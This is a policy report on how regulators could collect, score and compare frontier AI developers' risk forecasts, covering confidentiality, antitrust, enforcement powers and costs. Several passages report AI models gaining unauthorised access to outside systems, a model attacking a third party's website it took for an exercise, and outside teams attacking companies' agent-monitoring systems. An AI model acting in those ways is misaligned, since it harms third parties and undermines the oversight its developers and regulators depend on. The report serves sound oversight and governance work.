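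If safeguards prevent the harm a developer warned about, scoring the warning as a false alarm would discourage developers from giving warnings. A regulator should ask for two probabilities, one with the planned safeguards and one without, and score only the forecast whose conditions came about. It can sometimes test the other forecast indirectly. For example, if another company later publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the predicted misuse should begin to appear. The regulator can also test parts of a forecast, such as whether the model can complete a cyberattack on a simulated network, without waiting for real misuse.

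### Harm by a route nobody assessed

Anthropic's February definition of sabotage covered a model tampering with the organisation that used it, but not a model attacking a third party's website while believing this was part of an exercise. Anthropic could therefore have been right about sabotage as it defined it and still have missed what its models did in April.

The August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. thezvi objects that ruling out those eight doesn't rule out others, especially if the developer designed its defences with those eight in mind. This is a fair criticism of the report's conclusion, though such a list is still useful for deciding what to test.

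A regulator can deal with this by asking whether an outcome will happen, not how. The question "Will a model under test enter another organisation's systems without permission?" covers deliberate escape, a wrongly connected machine and any other cause. The developer can divide its estimate among the routes it knows, but it must also include an estimate for "any other route". If most incidents keep falling into that category, the developer's understanding of the danger is incomplete, even if its total estimate is about right.

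### What a developer has to record in advance

For a judgment to be scoreable, somebody who was not involved must be able to tell later whether it came true. A developer might file this with the regulator:

*From 1 January to 30 June 2027, there is a 3% chance that any model in our tests gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, by any route. We assume that the network controls in our current test policy are working on every machine.*

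This forecast specifies the event, the models, the period and a probability. It also includes the assumption that failed at Anthropic, so the regulator can see afterwards whether a developer was right for the wrong reason. If a break-in happens, the forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.94. One such result could be bad luck, so the developer should file perhaps 20 forecasts a year, covering events of increasing severity, such as an agent reaching the internet, an agent entering an outside system and an attack that costs its victim more than €1 million. The regulator would quickly learn how accurate the forecasts were for the less severe events. If those probabilities were consistently too low, it could treat the forecasts for more severe events with suspicion.

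The record must also specify in advance who decides the outcome and how thoroughly they must search for evidence. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by not searching its logs. An outside reviewer could examine a fixed sample of test transcripts, and the regulator could wait six months before closing each question, since Anthropic's first incident took three months to surface.

Developers should be free to change their forecasts as they learn more, provided they keep the old ones on file with their dates. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, points out that Anthropic published the report before reviewing the transcripts of a UK AI Security Institute incident involving Mythos 5. A dated update after that review would show whether and how much the new evidence had changed the company's judgment.

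## How can developers be compared without exposing their secrets?

Before a regulator can compare or score developers' risk judgments, the developers must hand over assumptions and test records they normally keep private. Some of this material would be dangerous if it leaked and some would only embarrass the company, so it doesn't all need the same protection.

### Four kinds of secret

| Material | Example | Who a leak would harm |
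|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Elicitation methods, unpublished test questions | The developer, and anyone who relies on the test |
| Hazardous detail | A method for making a virus more dangerous, an unpatched software flaw | The public |
| Unreleased model weights | The parameters of a model still in testing | The developer, and the public if a thief removes the safeguards |
| Embarrassing judgments | A 6% estimate for a model the company then released | Mainly the developer |

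Leaked test questions harm more than their owner because later models may learn the answers in training and score well without having the ability.

Comparing developers' risk judgments is useful only if the judgments are candid, and a company that expects publication may word its judgments to limit legal risk. This is a reason to keep even embarrassing judgments confidential, although the case for secrecy is weakest for them because the public might benefit from a leak.

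A regulator can avoid much of the risk of exposing secrets by choosing suitable cases. It can use an open-weight reference model, whose weights are already public, and a cyber case can state that a model found a serious flaw without describing the flaw. Developers still have to share their risk judgments with the regulator, because it needs them for the comparison.

### What banks reveal, and to whom

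The Basel Committee's 2013 report shows each of the 32 banks as an unnamed bar coloured by region, with at least seven banks in each region. A separate table numbers the banks and lists how many borrowers each one assessed. One North American bank provided estimates for 727 companies, well ahead of the next at 595, so a competitor might guess which bank it was. But the bars aren't labelled with the table's numbers, so the guess would not reveal whether that bank's estimates were low.

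This secrecy cost some accuracy, because the Committee had to do without loan sizes.

Bank supervisors tell each other much more than they tell the public. Under the European Commission's rules, a national supervisor must share its assessments of banks with the EBA and the other relevant supervisors within three months of receiving the EBA's yearly report. It must give its conclusions, reasons and view of how much each bank may be underestimating its capital requirement. AI regulators in different countries could use a similar arrangement.

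### Why six developers are harder to hide

Suppose six developers assess the same reference case. The regulator publishes their answers without names and adds whether each developer's own policy would require stronger safeguards at the level of risk it reported. The policies are public. Five require stronger safeguards at a risk of 1% or more, and developer F's requires them at 0.1% or more.

| Unnamed participant | Estimate | Does its policy require stronger safeguards? |
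|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Yes |
| 2 | 2% | Yes |
| 3 | 1.5% | Yes |
| 4 | 1% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.8% | No |
| 6 | 0.2% | Yes |

Participant 6 is the outlier, with an estimate about one-sixth of the median. An estimate of 0.2% triggers safeguards only under F's policy, so participant 6 must be F.

The regulator could drop the last column, but other clues would remain. Most real thresholds are written in words, and a participant that reports "CB-2 not reached" can only be Anthropic. If five of the six companies were American, colouring the bars by region would identify the sixth. Participants could also identify each other more easily than outsiders could, because each can rule itself out, leaving five candidates.

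Developers can learn about a rival's answer even from a median. Suppose the regulator publishes nothing and tells each developer only the median, which is 1.25%, halfway between the two middle answers. The developer that answered 1% knows it is in the lower half, so the third-lowest answer must be between 1% and 1.25%. Since the two middle answers add up to 2.5%, the fourth-lowest must be between 1.25% and 1.5%. The developer now knows a rival's answer to within a quarter of a percentage point, though not which rival gave it. F learns less because its own answer is so far from the median. It can infer only that the fourth-lowest answer is between 1.25% and 2.3%.

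Changes in the panel reveal more about individual answers. Suppose participant 3 joined this year, and the other five gave the same answers to the same case as they did last year, when the median was 1%. If the median is now 1.25%, the middle two answers must be 1% and 1.5%, so the newcomer, whose identity everyone knows, must have answered at least 1.5%.

Statisticians often protect individuals by adding random noise to a published average. As a rule of thumb, the noise must be about as large as the change one participant could cause. If answers can range from 0.001% to 10%, they span four units on the base-10 logarithmic scale, so one of six developers could shift the average by 4/6, or 0.67, which is a factor of 4.6. Noise of this size would hide most of the differences the regulator wants to report. With 600 participants, the factor would be only 1.02.

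### Ways to protect the material

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only to the regulator | Judgments | Outsiders can't check the regulator's work |
| Feedback by quartile | Judgments | Developers don't learn how large their gap is |
| Evidence files without hazardous detail | The public | Assessors may lose evidence they need |
| Cleared assessors | Hazardous detail, trade secrets | Few people qualify |
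| Secure hardware | Weights, test questions | It can run tests but not weigh their meaning |
| Evaluators on the developer's premises | Weights, trade secrets | The same team must visit every developer |

Reporting only to the regulator is the simplest way to protect developers' secrets, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator instead of the developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders would have the same doubt about a regulator that published nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

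With six participants, a quartile contains one or two developers, so thirds would work better. A developer in the lowest third would know that its answer was low, but not whether it was two or ten times lower than its peers'. The advantage is that it would have no median to aim for next time. The regulator could instead wait until it had 20 cases and tell each developer its average gap. That figure is more useful and reveals little about any single case, but a cynical developer told that its answers were a quarter of its peers' could multiply the next ones by four.

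To remove the hazard, a file on biological risk could replace a model's laboratory instructions with a statement that experts found seven of ten steps correct and two of them hard to find elsewhere. But the developers would then rely on the experts' opinion of what they are supposed to judge themselves. Software flaws are easier to share, because the regulator can usually include the full details once the owner has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix.

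For biology, the alternative is to show the original material to people with security clearance. The US National Nuclear Security Administration set a precedent in 2024, when it tested one of Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons in a classified setting. To take part in a comparison, each developer would need several cleared staff, who might not be the people who judge its risks in practice.

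**Secure computation.** Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A developer could load its model there, and a tester could load secret questions. Only the agreed result would come out, with a cryptographic certificate showing which program had run. This would work for a fixed test, but good elicitation requires people to read the model's answers and try something else. Staff would also have to debate what a score means outside the sealed area.

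Developers could also calculate an average without showing anyone their answers. With three companies, a company whose estimate is 1%, or −2 on the logarithmic scale, splits −2 into random pieces such as 5, −9 and 2. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, which do the same with their own estimates. Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces the total, and the three totals add up to the sum of the three estimates. Employers in Boston have used this kind of method to calculate pay gaps between men and women without revealing their payrolls. But it hides too much for a regulator, who needs to know which developers' judgments are low in order to investigate them.

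Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI system summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. They also describe four levels of assurance, the top two of which they think are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Evaluators have made more progress with another remedy, which is to work inside the company. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, and METR published accounts of both exercises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

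The closest thing to a trial of a confidential comparison is a METR pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, the evaluators had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their abilities and controls. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on the industry. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out this plan, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October 2026. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to, and free use of, their models.

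Four competing developers have each shown confidential material to the same outside organisation, METR, and at least one round ended in a public report. However, METR assessed the companies' risks itself, rather than asking all four to judge the same case and publishing how much their answers differed.

An assessor that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

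### What the confidentiality rules cover

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which is unrelated to the banking article of the same number, requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and may share confidential material with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement.

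They must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This could conflict with scoring old judgments, because the regulator must keep those judgments for years. The regulator should therefore state from the start that later scoring is one of its purposes for obtaining the data.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A regulator or outside reviewer with access to that text can check whether a company has used redaction to hide weak evidence. METR read the unredacted version when it reviewed one of Anthropic's sabotage reports.

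The Californian law also exempts certain documents from public-records requests, including developers' reports of serious incidents and their summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require developers to answer a common reference case, so the exemption doesn't list such answers. Keeping them confidential would require a separate exemption or reliance on the general rules for trade secrets, which might not cover a judgment that is merely embarrassing.

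From 2027, California must publish an anonymized, aggregated report on serious incidents each year. But readers would easily have known who an anonymous account of the Hugging Face breach was about.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also allows redactions. The state's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold information that could endanger someone's life or safety, and trade secrets whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position.

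### When rivals learn each other's judgments

Comparisons could also create problems under competition law by revealing too much to the developers themselves. If developer A learns that B has judged its unreleased model to be above a capability threshold, A can infer that B will launch late, and may feel less pressure to improve its own product or cut its price. If the two companies agreed on when to release, they could be illegally restricting competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see even a safety-motivated agreement to slow development as a restriction of output, and that existing American laws on joint research give only partial protection. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

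AI developers share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the agreement works. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to detect outsiders copying their models' outputs to build rival systems. The three companies were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other. Felstead argues that this kind of uncertainty can deter cooperation even when the legal fears are unfounded.

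American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who says everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

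Both sides can cite a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The statement supports sharing a warning about a new jailbreak, but it less clearly covers a rival's opinion of its own unreleased model, which gives clues about its launch plans.

The US once had more specific rules. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the two agencies have withdrawn both their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and their policy statements for health care, which had protected some exchanges of information. To qualify, a survey of health-care prices or wages had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%, in such a way that no reader could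 work out an individual provider's data. A median from six AI developers would meet the numerical conditions, but it might still let a reader work out one developer's data, as the earlier example shows. Although the rules no longer protect anyone, they are still a sensible guide for designing feedback.

Having a third party collect the data does not by itself protect developers from antitrust action. The American Action Forum points to the Justice Department's settlement with Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers. The department alleged that the reports Agri Stats sent back helped producers raise prices and cut output. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds that two US appeals courts have focused on whether a pricing tool pools competitors' non-public information, and that EU enforcers can act against information exchanges without proving a formal agreement.

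American agencies may issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) says they were taking comments until 21 May 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a continuing debate in November over whether safety cooperation needed clearer rules. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

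A regulator can avoid most of the difficulty by collecting each developer's answers separately and asking about old reference models, which reveal little about coming launches. Telling developers how they compare on a two-year-old open-weight model is fairly harmless, but telling them how rivals judged their own next models would be risky. In the US, the developers could also ask the Justice Department to review the plan beforehand, through its existing procedure for proposed business conduct.

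### Should the results carry names?

Banking offers precedents for both withholding and publishing names. The Basel Committee left banks' names off its charts, but the US Federal Reserve names each bank in its yearly stress-test results. The Committee also wanted banks to disclose more about their own risk estimates, because this could strengthen market discipline and prevent misunderstandings about why risk weights differed.

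The best argument for naming AI developers is that customers, insurers and investors could then react to one that judges its own risks leniently, which might worry the company more than a private letter from the regulator. Anonymity may also fail in such a small group, or be unfair to the other developers. If the regulator announces that one of six developers is far too optimistic, the other five stay under suspicion, and rumour may settle on the wrong one.

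However, an outlier may be right, or may differ only by chance if there are few cases. Readers might also wrongly conclude that the developer with the highest estimates has the most dangerous products, when it was only the most cautious judge of another developer's model. Developers that expected press coverage would have a strong reason to keep their estimates near the middle of the group.

These objections mostly concern early or isolated results. After 20 or more cases, a regulator could name each developer and publish its average gap, with the margin of error and the company's reply. It could wait a year, so that the figures reveal nothing about current launches, and leave out the answers to any case it plans to use again. Starting with the first round, it could also name any developer that refused to take part, since that requires no estimate of anyone's optimism.

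## Who could run the comparison, and what should follow from it?

Publicly naming developers that refuse to take part would put some pressure on them, but a regulator that could compel answers would not need that pressure. In December 2026, none of the likely candidates to run the comparison had an express power to make developers assess the same case.

| Candidate | What developers must give it | Could it require answers to a common case? |
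|---|---|---|
| The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, further information and access to models | Perhaps, but the law does not mention it |
| The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing, because access depends on agreements | No |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks, reports on internal risks, incident reports | No |
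| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever each developer agrees to | No |

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. It can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

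The Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks. The Office could argue that it can't tell whether a developer does this properly without seeing how the developer interprets a standard file of evidence. The developer could reply that a request for information covers what it already knows, not new work on somebody else's model. The Office's argument would be easier to defend for a file that takes three days to read than for a full test that takes 20. The Office could avoid the dispute by adding a common case to a future version of the Code of Practice, but that would bind only the companies that signed it.

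So far, the Office has asked developers about their own conduct. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of these requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Asking two companies similar questions is a step towards comparing them, but each still answers about its own incidents.

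The Office has a much clearer power to test models itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is not enough to assess compliance or if the Office is investigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request source code, model weights and all the access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't record secret test questions. Under European law, the Office can therefore test every developer's model in the same way more easily than it can make every developer judge the same model.

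### Britain and the United States

AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. AISI could prepare good reference cases from its own tests, but developers would have to agree to assess them.

Delaney and colleagues describe the Californian and New York laws as substantially identical. A developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on the risks of using its models internally every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could also comply with both laws without assessing the same case as a competitor.

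California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A settlement could require OpenAI, but not the other developers, to take part in a comparison. Congress could require all of them to take part. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That makes a federal law more likely, but it doesn't yet give anyone the power to require a comparison.

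The White House accord of September 2026 has the widest membership. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) as signatories. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But if each company chooses its own auditor and negotiates its own terms, the auditors' reports will be as hard to compare as the companies' system cards.

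Somebody could at least give all the auditors the same file and compare their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The proposed body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, so it would be well placed to organise this test.

### What embedded evaluators can do so far

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord and promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic has largely kept this promise with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may object to the redactions in public. Other evaluators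 have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that they have far less access than an employee. Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce for six weeks, and none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and can choose which employees they meet. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot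 as much more restrictive than promised. In OpenAI's favour, no law required these arrangements, and Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Even generous access to one company doesn't let an evaluator compare it with others. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team works in isolation, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the design of its models partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. These protections are sensible, but they stop METR from freely comparing what it learns at Anthropic with what it learns at OpenAI. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners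 report to an authority that also supervises the bank's competitors.

### What a voluntary exercise could do, and who would stay out

Even before any law required a comparison, a voluntary one would show which cases developers misunderstand and how much their answers ordinarily differ. The size of that ordinary difference determines how many cases a regulator needs. METR could organise the exercise, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already shown it non-public evidence for a joint report over which the companies had no editorial control.

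SpaceXAI did not take part in that report. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed the EU's Code of Practice and that X signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses one scheme may join another, as Meta did with METR's, so these refusals are weak evidence of who would refuse a comparison.

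The comparison would suffer most from the absence of a developer that expects to look lenient. In the earlier example with five developers, if E doesn't take part, the spread for case 1 falls from a factor of 3.1 to 1.8, and agreement appears to improve only because the outlier is missing. If the exercise runs every year and companies drop out after a bad result, the published figures will show steady improvement even if nobody changes how they judge risk.

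Cautious developers might also decline to take part, for example because their lawyers fear that a plaintiff will quote a high estimate in court. If B, which gave the highest estimate, did not take part, the median would fall to 0.75% and E's estimate would look 7.5 times too low instead of ten times.

To address this, the organiser can publish the list of companies it invited and report trends only for those that took part every year. It can't correct for the missing answers by guessing them. Governments could also make participation a condition of selling AI to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend using public procurement this way to encourage audits.

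### One yearly cycle

A regulator might organise the year like this:

| Months | What happens | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| January | The regulator chooses two models for full testing and ten files of results | It records its own estimates and its definition of an outlier |
| February to April | Developers assess the cases and file sealed answers | Every developer sees all the questions and replies about the cases |
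| May | The regulator opens the answers together and analyses them | It separates ranking from level, and testing from interpretation |
| June | The regulator questions the outliers | It puts the same questions to a developer near the median |
| July to September | Outsiders check disputed assumptions, then everyone answers again | Developers see the new evidence but not each other's figures |
| October to December | The regulator writes its report | It keeps both sets of answers, and developers may correct factual errors |

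Developers could suggest cases but should not choose them, since each would favour the kind of case it expects to look good on. Twelve cases a year would give the regulator 24 after two years, within the 20 to 30 suggested earlier. One of the cases should be an old one with its identifying details changed.

A developer can seal its answers by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The developer then can't secretly revise its answers after hearing a rumour about its competitors' answers, and the regulator can't secretly alter them either. The file should include the assumption behind each step.

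The second round shows whether new evidence changes anyone's mind. If an outlier moves towards its peers and can point to the evidence that persuaded it, the regulator learns something about the risk. If it moves without giving a reason, it may only be trying to avoid attention. It is therefore better to use the first answers to measure how a developer normally judges risk and the second to estimate the danger.

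### What should happen to an outlier?

If a developer's risk estimates average a fifth of its peers', one response is an automatic penalty, such as compulsory extra safeguards for any developer whose average is below a third of the peer median. This is attractive for a small regulator because a large developer can employ more specialists and produce a plausible defence of almost any assumption. Under a fixed rule, the regulator would not have to win that argument or prove bad faith. Unnecessary safeguards would cost the developer some money, but the public could lose much more if the estimates were too low and nobody acted.

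But developers would respond by moving their answers towards the median, so the regulator would no longer learn what they believe. The rule would also punish a developer for being right when its peers were wrong. Automatic penalties are better suited to clear failures, such as missing the deadline, comparing answers with a competitor or repeatedly failing to find planted abilities.

The regulator could instead only ask questions. A developer that expects nothing worse than a letter has less reason to distort its answers, and it may have a good explanation for its assumption. Writing the explanation down can also change a company's mind, especially if some of its own staff had already objected to the assumption. Some banks told the Basel Committee that they changed their models after supervisors followed up.

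A developer that benefits from judging risk to be low could also respond every year without changing anything. The regulator would also depend on employees being willing to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now speak less freely.

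A better response is to ask the developer which assumption explains most of the gap, then have outsiders test that assumption. In the earlier cyber example, developer A gave attackers inside the control systems a 10% chance of causing a blackout before defenders stopped them, and developer B gave them 50%. An outside team could stage 20 attacks on a simulated electricity company with real defenders:

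- Nine successes would be unremarkable if B were right, but if A were right there would be only about a one in 17,000 chance of so many.
- Five successes would fit neither figure well, and both developers should reconsider.
- Four successes would be about 19 times as likely under A's figure as under B's. The outlier would have the better estimate, and the regulator should question its peers.

If the evidence goes against the outlying developer, it should have to use the new figure in its current risk judgments or explain why the figure doesn't apply to them. The consequence then depends on evidence rather than distance from the median, so developers gain little by copying the median.

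Replication has limits. The defenders in a staged attack know it is coming, and nobody can stage a criminal group's decision to attack. For assumptions that can't be tested this way, the regulator can only record the disagreement and score it later if events allow.

Whoever repeats the disputed step must also be independent and do more than check the developer's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine whether a developer's work supports its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey was mainly confirmatory, but testing a disputed assumption about defenders requires a new measurement.

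A pattern of unusually low answers could already help the AI Office to justify evaluating a developer's current model under Article 92 of the AI Act. The answers alone wouldn't allow it to order emergency measures, such as keeping a model off the market, because those require a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and an unusual opinion about a reference case doesn't break any rule.

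### Cost and competence

No one has published a budget for such an exercise, but the specimen conditions allow a rough estimate. Each full test takes 80 working days and €200,000 of computing. If three people each spend three days on every file, two tests and ten files a year take 250 working days per developer. At an assumed €2,000 a day, including overheads, the yearly total with computing is €900,000 per developer, or €4.5 million for five.

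This is small compared with what some companies already plan to spend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

The regulator would need another 250 staff days to make its own estimates, and perhaps 600 to prepare the cases, analyse the answers and question developers. That is about four full-time staff, excluding the second round and any outside replication. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, so the comparison would occupy a ninth of them. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

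Finding suitable people may be harder than paying for them, because those who know the developers best will often have the most connections to them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the past 12 months. Apollo Research and Transluce have just signed agreements with OpenAI. Accenture has an even closer tie to Anthropic, which funds Accenture's evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it.

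The volume of material is also a problem. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A regulator that asks for complete test records should first make sure it has enough people to read them.

### Should the regulator test the models itself instead?

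A regulator with 36 evaluators could reasonably decide that it can't spare the time to run comparisons. Its own tests examine the models people are about to use, while a comparison measures how companies judge a reference model that may be two years old. A test result showing that a model is dangerous is useful even if every developer is equally optimistic. The AI Office also has firmer legal grounds for testing than for running comparisons. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

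This objection is right that a regulator's ability to test models should come first. Without it, the regulator has no good way to tell which side of a disagreement is correct, and may end up treating the median as the truth.

But its tests can't replace the developers' judgments. Delaney and colleagues note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An outside regulator may not learn about such a model until much of that period has passed, and until then the safeguards depend on what the developer believes. Test results also need interpretation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the test's specific settings.

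If a comparison shows that one developer regularly needs stronger evidence than its peers before it calls a model dangerous, the regulator should examine that developer's new models earlier and more thoroughly. The regulator could begin the comparison with the ten files alone, which would take 90 days of its assessors' time and no computing, and add full tests once it had the staff.
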